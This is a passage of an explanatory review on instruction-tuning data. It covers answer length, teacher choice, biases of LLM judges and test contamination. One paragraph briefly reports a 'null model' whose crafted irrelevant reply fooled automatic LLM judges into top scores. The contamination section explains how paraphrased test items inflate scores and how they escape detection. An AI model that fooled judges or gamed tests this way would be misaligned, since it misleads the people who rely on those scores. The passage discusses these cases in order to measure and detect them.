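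A little evidence suggests that length is not the whole explanation. When three nodes were added to instructions in 1,147 of 6,206 longer conversations, LLaMA 2's win rate rose from 84.6 to 86.2 percent while its answers became slightly shorter. But the gain is only about 13 prompts out of 805, which could be chance.

### Selecting the longest answers

If long answers raise scores, sorting a dataset by answer length should work as a selection method. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest answers. On 1,030 prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model 46.3 percent of the time and a model tuned on the LIMA pairs 28.3 percent of the time, with ties on the rest. It also preferred the model to those tuned on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 pairs with the highest ChatGPT grades. Most of the longest answers had a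 grade of 3.5, below AlpaGasus's cut-off of 4.5.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much the same. On a scale where 1 means equal performance, the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers scored 1.46 against a random 1,000, while pairs with high ChatGPT grades scored 1.10. The 1,000 shortest answers scored only 0.15 against the full dataset. Selecting long answers isn't completely reliable, since 1,000 long answers from the WizardLM data lost to the full set, and Shen needed 4,200 to beat it.

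Both papers tried to rule out the judge's preference for long answers as the explanation for their results. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues first prevented the competing models from stopping before 150 tokens. The competitors still lost, but the test was unfair because a model that has finished its answer can only pad it. In a better test with Mistral 7B, they asked the full-Alpaca model for several paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the longest-answer model. GPT-4 still preferred the longest-answer model. People who were told to ignore length also preferred it, choosing it over the full-Alpaca model in 71 percent of 425 comparisons.

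Shen instead told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdicts, and 94 percent of the verdicts stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because a judge with a strong length bias might be unable to follow the instruction.

On AlpacaEval 2, length made much less difference than a change in how the answers were written. These are results for Llama 2 7B from Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues:

| Training data | Win rate | Average answer, characters |
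| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 586 |
| 1,000 highest grades | 2.69 | 745 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest answers | 3.16 | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest answers, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00 | 1,732 |

Training on the longest answers beat training on the full dataset by only three or four prompts out of 805. Rewriting those answers nearly doubled the win rate, and the trained model's own answers became slightly shorter. GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, using a prompt to criticize each answer and write a better one, with suggestions to adjust the detail and add bullet points. The improvement could therefore come from formatting, better content or GPT-3.5 being a stronger teacher than text-davinci-003.

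Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, on tests with known answers, tuning on either the longest or the highest-graded answers raised the average score by about a point over the untuned model. Shen reports an average of 49.9 after tuning on the longest answers, 47.9 after tuning on random ones and 47.4 before tuning. Nearly half of the lead over random selection comes from the reasoning test BBH. Most of that BBH lead arose because tuning on random pairs lowered the score from 39.6 to 35.2, while tuning on the longest answers raised it slightly, to 41.3.

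Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks in the dataset. By Shen's count, "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" are the main verbs in about 70 percent of the instructions with the longest Alpaca answers. To test length alone, a builder would need to compare long and short answers to the same instructions. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by length helped Llama but not Qwen2.

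### Answer length with a fixed token budget

Neither paper on the longest answers matched the number of training tokens. In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures under a fixed budget:

- Length, the number of tokens in the whole example.
- Response ratio, the number of answer tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
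- Semantic density, which is higher when the answer uses rarer words.
- Alignment, the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer, according to a small language model.

They sorted the examples by each measure and split the list into three bins with about the same total number of tokens. They then tuned a separate model on each bin, using two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 runs. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out examples (lower is better). Claude Sonnet 5 also rated answers to 100 held-out prompts.

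Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its top bin clearly had the best perplexity, and its judge scores were towards the high end for all four combinations of model and dataset. Alignment also looked promising on Natural Instructions, though its top bin stood out less. On FLAN, the middle alignment bin did best.

Necula and colleagues suspected that alignment was partly standing in for response ratio. Nearly half of the examples with the highest response ratios were in alignment's top bin on Natural Instructions, but in its middle bin on FLAN. They tested this by removing examples:

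1. They removed the examples with the highest response ratios from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again. The middle bin lost its advantage.
2. They put those examples back, removed the ones with the highest alignment, and sorted by response ratio. The results hardly changed.

This test is useful when two measures overlap. Here it suggests that response ratio explains much of alignment's apparent effect, but alignment explains little of response ratio's apparent effect.

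The top bin may do better simply because it contains more answer text, which provides most or all of the training signal. The bins matched total tokens, not answer tokens. On Natural Instructions, the median example in the top bin has a prompt of 134.5 tokens and an answer of 9, while the medians for the other two bins are 162.5 and 1. Judging by these medians, the top bin contains roughly ten times as much answer text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that answer-heavy examples are better per answer token. Giving every bin the same number of answer tokens would be a fairer test.

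The "long" answers here are also very short, with a median of 9 tokens on Natural Instructions and 24.5 on FLAN. Answers in examples with a low response ratio are often labels such as "positive", while those in examples with a high ratio are often questions, story endings or reviews. The study therefore mostly compares labelling tasks with writing tasks, and is of little help to a builder choosing between answers of 200 and 800 tokens. Necula and colleagues used a single random seed and a tenth of each dataset, and the confidence intervals for the judge scores overlap heavily.

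### Keeping the teacher the same

A new dataset often has a new teacher as well. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003 and Evol-Instruct's from the newer ChatGPT, so comparing the two datasets directly would have tested the teachers as well as the instructions. To make the comparison fair, *WizardLM* replaced Alpaca's answers with new ones from ChatGPT. But it still describes the Alpaca model in the comparison as trained on data from text-davinci-003. The replacement may have applied only to the seed pairs in WizardLM's own training set, in which case WizardLM's lead over Alpaca still includes any effect of the change of teacher.

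Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, measured how much the teacher matters. They gave the same 100,000 instructions to models from several families and tuned five small base models on each teacher's answers. Including GPT-4, which they tested on a second set of instructions, they compared 20 teachers. They also tuned the larger Llama 3.1 8B on answers from some of them. The table averages the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate for three of the students:

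| Teacher | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.8 | 10.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.8 | 15.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.9 | 12.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4 | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.6 | 7.7 | 16.0 |

Changing the teacher can double a score even when the instructions stay the same, which is a serious problem for any comparison in which the teacher differs.

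Xu, Jiang and colleagues emphasize that a larger teacher in the same family can produce a worse student, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox, but the evidence for this is less clear. Among the Qwen2.5 teachers, the largest was the best for both Llama students and second best for Qwen2.5 3B, behind that student's own instruction-tuned version. Many of the reversals are small. When they tuned the 4B student on four different samples of 80,000 instructions, the average score had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a gap of less than a point between two single runs means little. It is safer to conclude that a teacher's size is a poor predictor of how well its students score than that larger teachers are worse.

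GPT-4 did surprisingly badly as a teacher. On the second set of instructions, the 4B student scored 5.7 with GPT-4's answers and 16.2 with those from Qwen2.5 72B. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges scored them lower for it. If so, part of the teacher effect comes from length. Both benchmarks use model judges, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-4's student had learned less or just wrote in a style that the judges score lower.

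### Compatibility between teacher and student

Xu, Jiang and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility, comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook given to primary school pupils. They note that students often did better with teachers from their own family. Gemma 2 2B, for example, learned best from its own instruction-tuned version. They measure a teacher's value to a student as

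CAR = average reward / (1 + 3 × average loss)

Compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) divides the reward for a teacher's answers by one plus three times the loss. The reward comes from a separate reward model, and the loss is the untuned student's loss on those answers. If one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, their CAR is 10 / 2.5 = 4.0. A teacher with a higher reward of 11 but a loss of 0.8 has a lower CAR of 11 / 3.4 = 3.2.

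CAR's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the actual results across the five small students. Ranking by reward alone gave 0.871, so adjusting for compatibility added very little. With a weaker reward model, the average correlation was slightly lower with the adjustment (0.798) than without it (0.804). Compatibility may well matter, but this formula's results are weak evidence that it does.

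More recent studies use maths tests with known answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the scores. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tuned five students on solutions from 11 teachers and averaged three runs for each pairing. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1 on the tests, and a Qwen2.5 7B student tuned on its solutions scored 47.3. Qwen3 8B scored only 82.5, but its student scored 52.0.

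The teachers' solutions could still differ in correctness. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by training only on questions that all nine of its teachers had answered correctly. More accurate teachers still did not reliably produce better students. However, this restriction also removes the hard questions that only strong teachers can answer, where their help should be most valuable.

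Stronger teachers do sometimes produce better students. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compares three teachers on the same prompts and reports that the strongest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, produced the best student. Two of the three teachers were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so their styles may have been similar enough for the difference in ability to show.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to predict which teacher will suit a student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase some questions in up to 100 tokens, and finds that the best teachers are those whose wording gives the untuned student the lowest loss. Yang and colleagues measured the loss on full solutions instead, and found that the teacher with the lowest loss was not the best. Qwen2.5 7B scored 47.6 after training on solutions from Magistral Small (loss 0.55), 52.0 with Qwen3 8B (0.65) and 42.7 with GPT-OSS 20B (1.36). A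 student may learn little from solutions that are already very familiar or too unfamiliar to follow.

Yang and colleagues therefore divide the average rank of a text's tokens in the student's predictions by the tokens' average loss. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. If it ranks second in the student's predictions, the ratio is 2 / 3.0 = 0.7, and if it ranks twelfth, the ratio is 4.0. A low ratio marks text that the student is unlikely to write but whose tokens still rank near the top of its predictions. The ratio predicted their results well, with an average correlation of 0.86. But when Hu and colleagues used it to choose among correct answers, their 7B student averaged 46.9 over six tests, compared with 60.3 for their own method. Running a small trial on the student is still safer than relying on any of these formulas.

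### Is length a confound or part of quality?

A confound is something that changes along with the supposed cause and could explain the result instead. Length is often a confound, but it can also be one of the ways better data improves a model. A harder instruction may need a longer answer, and training on that answer may teach the model to cover every part of a request. In that case, holding length fixed would hide part of the benefit of harder instructions.

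The right control depends on the claim. If a paper claims that complex instructions cause a gain, training on them should beat training on long answers to simple instructions, which are cheaper to produce. If it claims only that users get better answers, longer answers can count as an improvement when users want the extra detail.

Shen read 50 comparisons that the longest-answer model had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful. A worse answer won because of its detail in only four comparisons. This is one person's view of their own method, but it suggests that detail decided most of the wins and usually made the answers more helpful. The result also depends on the prompts, because a request for a five-day itinerary benefits more from detail than a question about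 Tanzania's capital does.

In maths, extra length can help a model reach the right answer because it can work through the steps first, but more isn't always better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts and finds that they pick up their teachers' typical reasoning and answer lengths. Two students had similar scores, although their median reasoning lengths were 4,109 and 2,936 tokens. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student. To test whether length is useful, a builder can have the same teacher shorten its answers without dropping necessary content, then tune a second model on the short versions. If the second model scores as well on questions with known answers and users are equally satisfied, the extra length only made the first model slower and more expensive to run.

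## Reading scores given by a judge model

Much of the evidence for better instruction data consists of verdicts from a judge model, which answer length and other factors can sway. Each step in turning two answers into a score can introduce a bias, and some of these biases favour one kind of training data over another.

### From two answers to a ranking

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe how Arena-Hard produces a score:

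1. The tested model answers the 500 questions, which the baseline model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, has already answered.
2. The judge, a later version of GPT-4, gets a question, both answers and instructions on what to look for. It writes its own answer, explains its reasoning and picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".
3. The judge then compares the same answers in the opposite order, so that a preference for whichever comes first cancels out. This makes 1,000 verdicts.
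4. Software fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and reports a win rate against the baseline.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a rating r, chosen so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r of B − r of A) / 400))

If A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent, of their comparisons. Chatbot Arena applies the same formula to human votes. AlpacaEval uses a simpler method. For each of 805 prompts, its judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate.

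Feuer and colleagues changed parts of the Arena-Hard procedure one at a time. The choice of baseline and the wording of the judge's instructions mattered most. Leaving out the second comparison, or the judge's own answer, made little difference. Even replacing the questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the models' ranking. The judge seems to respond to something models do on every subject, which could be general ability or a manner of writing.

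Changing the judge model or its instructions can change scores substantially. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-answer pairs as right or wrong. Design choices rarely affected the judges' accuracy but did affect their leniency, which fell by 28.9 percentage points with more detailed instructions and differed by up to 56.1 points between judges. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same judge with the same instructions.

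A judge can also change its verdict when it repeats the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts flip at a high randomness setting, or about 14 on 100 questions. If each flip is equally likely to help or hurt a model, most cancel out, but the win rate on those 100 questions still typically moves by √13.6, or about 3.7 points.

Grading answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, seems especially noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that a gain must exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median gain in the papers it examined was 0.28, and all 17 gains on MT-Bench were too small. Auto Evol-Instruct's lead of 0.63 over the seed data on MT-Bench's ten-point scale equals about 0.3 on the 0-to-5 scale, below even the lowest threshold.

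### What Arena-Hard's judge rewards

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to list five criteria, and had the judge give a verdict on each one as well as an overall verdict. They compared several differently tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and a few other models. These are the correlations with the overall score, averaged over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
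| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They conclude that judges give style and completeness far more weight than the other criteria. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because a judge's general preference for an answer may raise its grades on every criterion. Their factor analysis, which looks for grades that rise and fall together, supports that explanation, since it largely groups style and completeness with correctness. The style grade also doesn't seem to follow its definition. The instructions define good style as varied prose without generic introductions or unnecessary lists, yet the published sample from the highest-scoring model begins "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of lists.

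Their next experiment is more convincing because it changes the answers themselves. They took the highest-scoring model's answers, altered them in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

These losses are relative, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the errors, 15 with the concise answers and below 2 with the sarcastic ones. The judge penalized short answers heavily even though it was instructed not to favour longer ones.

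The changes differ in size, however. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, one per answer. In the published sample, the error affects one line of a reply about a page long. For the other three versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the entire answer. For the concise version, the researchers also instructed it to delete helpful tips and code comments, so part of the 63 percent may be a fair penalty for missing content. Most users would probably also reject an answer that mocks them.

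A better test would spread errors through the whole answer and use a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini. It would also have people judge the same altered answers, since they may be lenient about errors too. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, report a worrying bias in how people and models rate answers with deliberate factual errors.

### The same datasets on tests with known answers

If judges reward style this strongly, a dataset could raise Arena-Hard scores without improving anything else. To check, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". It has 152,380 questions with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B tuned on three public datasets, before and after DPO:

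| Training data | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Tülu 2 mix | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 260,000 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Tülu 2 mix + DPO | 390,000 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
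| Magpie + DPO | 510,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Magpie is a dataset in which an already tuned model wrote both the instructions and the answers. Before DPO, training on Magpie gave an Arena-Hard score four times as high as training on the Tülu 2 mix, but lower scores on all three groups of tests with known answers. A builder choosing by Arena-Hard alone would have picked the dataset that did worse on those tests. Similarly, IFD had a much higher AlpacaEval score but a lower average over seven tests. DPO also raised the Arena-Hard score every time, while world knowledge scores fell by one or two points.

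The differences in instruction following and safety, about seven points each, are large enough to take seriously. The 1.9-point difference in world knowledge is less certain, because three groups each tuned Llama 3 8B on the Tülu 2 data and their models' averages ranged from 21.9 to 24.3 on LiveBench, one of the tests in SOS-Bench. UltraChat's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 here but 4.4 in another of the paper's tables.

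Across the public datasets they examined, Feuer and colleagues found that dataset size and prompt diversity predicted SOS-Bench scores better than curation method did. This pattern did not hold on Arena-Hard. When they repeated the analysis with Mistral 7B, the correlations were weaker but the trend was the same.

The existing datasets being compared also differ in their teachers, topics and answer lengths, so the comparison doesn't show that adding data causes the improvement. In the same table, the Tülu 2 mix beat Magpie despite being smaller. The evidence for diversity comes from comparing general datasets with specialist ones. Tuning on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath gave a maths score of only 3.3, while Meta's Llama 3 Instruct scored 13.8. But Numina-CoT, another maths dataset, reached 13.0, which is within the margin of error of Llama 3 Instruct's score. Meta's model is also a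 finished product, so its lead may come from more than diverse prompts.

SOS-Bench also has weaknesses as a measure of alignment. Feuer and colleagues count a model as more honest if it scores higher on the world-knowledge tests, which include coding and maths. They acknowledge that honesty involves more than this. A model that can answer a question correctly could still give a false answer, or it could present a guess with confidence.

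Scores on tests with known answers can also depend on format. One Mistral model tuned on UltraChat averaged 14.1 on LiveBench with one chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) and 3.8 with another. A low score can result from incorrect formatting rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval 2 tries to remove the advantage of long answers statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit this regression to the judge's verdicts:

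P(win) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. In the length term, φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model, and tanh levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. The corrected win rate is the average probability over all the prompts with the length term set to zero.

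Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the model has a logistic(−0.4 + 0.61) = 55 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is logistic(−0.4) = 40 percent. This model writes worse answers than the baseline but wins more than half the time because its answers are longer.

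Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Concise, uncorrected | Concise, corrected | Standard, uncorrected | Standard, corrected | Detailed, uncorrected | Detailed, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
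| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could raise GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers from 50 to 64 percent. After the correction, the gain is less than two points. Length still has some effect for the other models, perhaps because detailed answers really are more useful or because the regression is too simple to capture all of the bias.

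The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. People prefer longer answers too, so if the judge's preference for length had matched theirs, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. The judge therefore probably favored length more than people do, although the evidence is not quite conclusive (p = 0.07).

Length control doesn't remove a preference for lists, a friendly tone or bold text, or protect a benchmark from deliberate manipulation. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and top scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The researchers designed that reply to fool the judge, so ordinary training data may not have a similar effect. Still, a high win rate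 alone can't prove that a model's answers are useful, or even that they address the prompts, so it helps to read some of the answers when checking a surprising gain.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

Many builders use one strong model to write the training answers and the same model, or a closely related one, to judge the student model trained on them. The student therefore learns to write like its judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this overlap affects scores. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and tuned a separate student on each model's answers. The three models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

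For each student in a pair, they calculate

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and average the two results. If a student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other one does, its leakage is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20 percent.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
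| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own student, or that the two have the same preferences, because the score measures only disagreement between judges.

The effect shrinks as the judge and teacher become less closely related. For the first pair with Mistral students, leakage fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and to 2.8 percent with older models from the same companies. Leakage was also much higher with instruction tuning than with DPO, where it was 5.2 percent when the teachers supplied only preferences between answers.

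Much of the leakage seems to come from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, though it fell less between the Llama and Gemini students. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so 82 percent of the time.

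Leakage doesn't always decide the result. In the comparison of 20 teachers by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, the student trained on GPT-4's answers did badly on two benchmarks that normally use GPT-4 as the judge. Public leaderboards also provide only weak evidence of leakage. Three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT's answers, ranked only 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. A builder can easily check for leakage by repeating the evaluation with a judge from a different company. If the gain disappears, the student may only have learned the first judge's style from the new data.

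### Manner and human preference

Defenders of judge models can reply that these benchmarks are meant to predict what people prefer, and do so well. People also care about how an answer is presented. A clear, friendly, well-organised answer is easier to use than a terse one with the same facts, so scoring it higher isn't necessarily a mistake.

There is good evidence that judge scores agree with human votes when the models differ widely. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, and 0.51 between Arena-Hard and LiveBench. Their claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong, since 0.51 is a moderate correlation and eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

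In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. Visitors then voted on the results without knowing which model was which. Scores on WildBench, a judge-scored test of real user requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, but competition maths scores did not track the human ratings.

But a paper about training data usually compares two similar models, and a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that a small gain matches human preference. In the second stage of the same study, the agents received the votes on their models and trained for three more days. Changes in benchmark scores then were not clearly related to changes in human ratings (a correlation of −0.19, though with only ten models).

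Human votes have a length problem too, since the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes in the first stage. Chatbot Arena therefore has its own correction, style control, which LMSYS introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Each difference is relative:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

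The length difference is measured as a share of the two answers' combined length, so it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena has applied style control by default since May 2025. In August 2025, however, its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that the ranking for search-based answers would not use it for now, because style had different effects there.

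Correcting a ranking for style can change it without improving it. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. If style were pure bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests of ability. But its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after correcting for formatting alone and to 0.64 with the full correction. The uncertainty is large, but there is no sign of an improvement.

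Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't distinguish between with their data. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or better models may format well as part of answering well, in which case the correction removes some real quality. They recommend publishing rankings with and without the correction. It makes sense for dataset papers to report both scores too, because a gain that appears only in the uncorrected score depends on length or formatting, whether or not users value them.

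Huang and colleagues report a case where even the style-controlled rating is hard to interpret. The agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the votes to retrain its model, and the median length of the model's answers rose from 61 to 508 tokens. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own tuned version of the base model to 35 points below. The improvement could be real, since the original answers may have been too short to be useful, but the style correction may also have failed to remove the whole effect of such a large change in length.

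### Newer judges

An experiment can separate the explanations by keeping the content fixed and changing only the presentation. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five models from 2024 and 2025. A positive score means that the judge preferred the longer or the formatted answer, and the scale runs from −1 to 1:

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
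| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The order of the answers, a well-known problem with early judges, hardly mattered: every model scored 0.04 or less on this measure. Preferences for length were mixed, and all five judges usually recognised when a shorter answer was incomplete. But four of them strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap suggests that these judges overvalue formatting, even if users like some of it.

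In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models chose the longer of two summaries in about 74 percent of decided pairs, although the average difference was only 13 to 14 words. The extra words may have contained useful information, so this preference may not be entirely bias.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the preferences of judge models with those of people. A panel of judge models preferred stories by reasoning models to stories by ordinary models in 59 of 60 pairs. When people compared the stories on separate qualities, they favoured the reasoning models in 58 percent of their votes, while the judge models did so in at least 87 percent of decisive comparisons. The gap was partly associated with surface style.

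Better judging procedures help somewhat. Soumik had judges grade each answer on five criteria, reason step by step and compare the pair in both orders, counting it as a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two, reached the highest agreement, at 71.0 percent. Some disagreement is unavoidable because human experts don't always pick the same winner. A builder can estimate how much comes from the judge by having people compare a sample of the same answers.

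## Checking whether the data was built for the test

Tests with known answers avoid a judge's biases, but training data can resemble the test questions so closely that a high score reveals little else. Here is a shortened question from GSM8K, with invented training examples that could help a model answer it:

| | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Test question | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? |
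| Copy | The same question, with the answer $18 |
| Paraphrase | Janet collects 16 duck eggs daily, has three for breakfast, uses four in muffins and gets $2 for each one left. What are her daily earnings? |
| Practice | A baker makes 40 rolls, gives away six and sells the rest for $3 each. How much does the baker earn? |

Training data is contaminated if it includes copies or paraphrases of test questions, because the model can then recall the answers without working them out. Training on other problems of the same kind is legitimate, since the model still has to solve the test questions.

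Including copies of a test in the tuning data can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5 7B on six maths and science tests. The version tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5, and the one tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3. That is more than halfway from 42.5 to 61.2, the average for a version tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

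Tuning a model on paraphrased test questions can raise its score almost as much as tuning it on the originals. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test questions, and its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3. Tuning on the original questions raised it to 100.

The line between a paraphrase and practice is less clear. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem that matches a test problem except for its names and numbers, and they leave open whether this is contamination. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) defines contamination much more broadly, to include synthetic problems of a similar type. By that definition, the question about the baker could be contamination too.

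### What the usual checks miss

The most common check looks for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. This check is quick, but it misses reworded questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues' paraphrase of the duck question shares at most four consecutive words with the original. The check can also produce false matches, for example between two different MMLU algebra questions that both have the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

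Another check converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for pairs with similar embeddings. This catches many paraphrases, but the right similarity cut-off varies by subject. On MMLU, a cut-off of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. One embedding model missed nearly all the test questions that the researchers had translated into Chinese.

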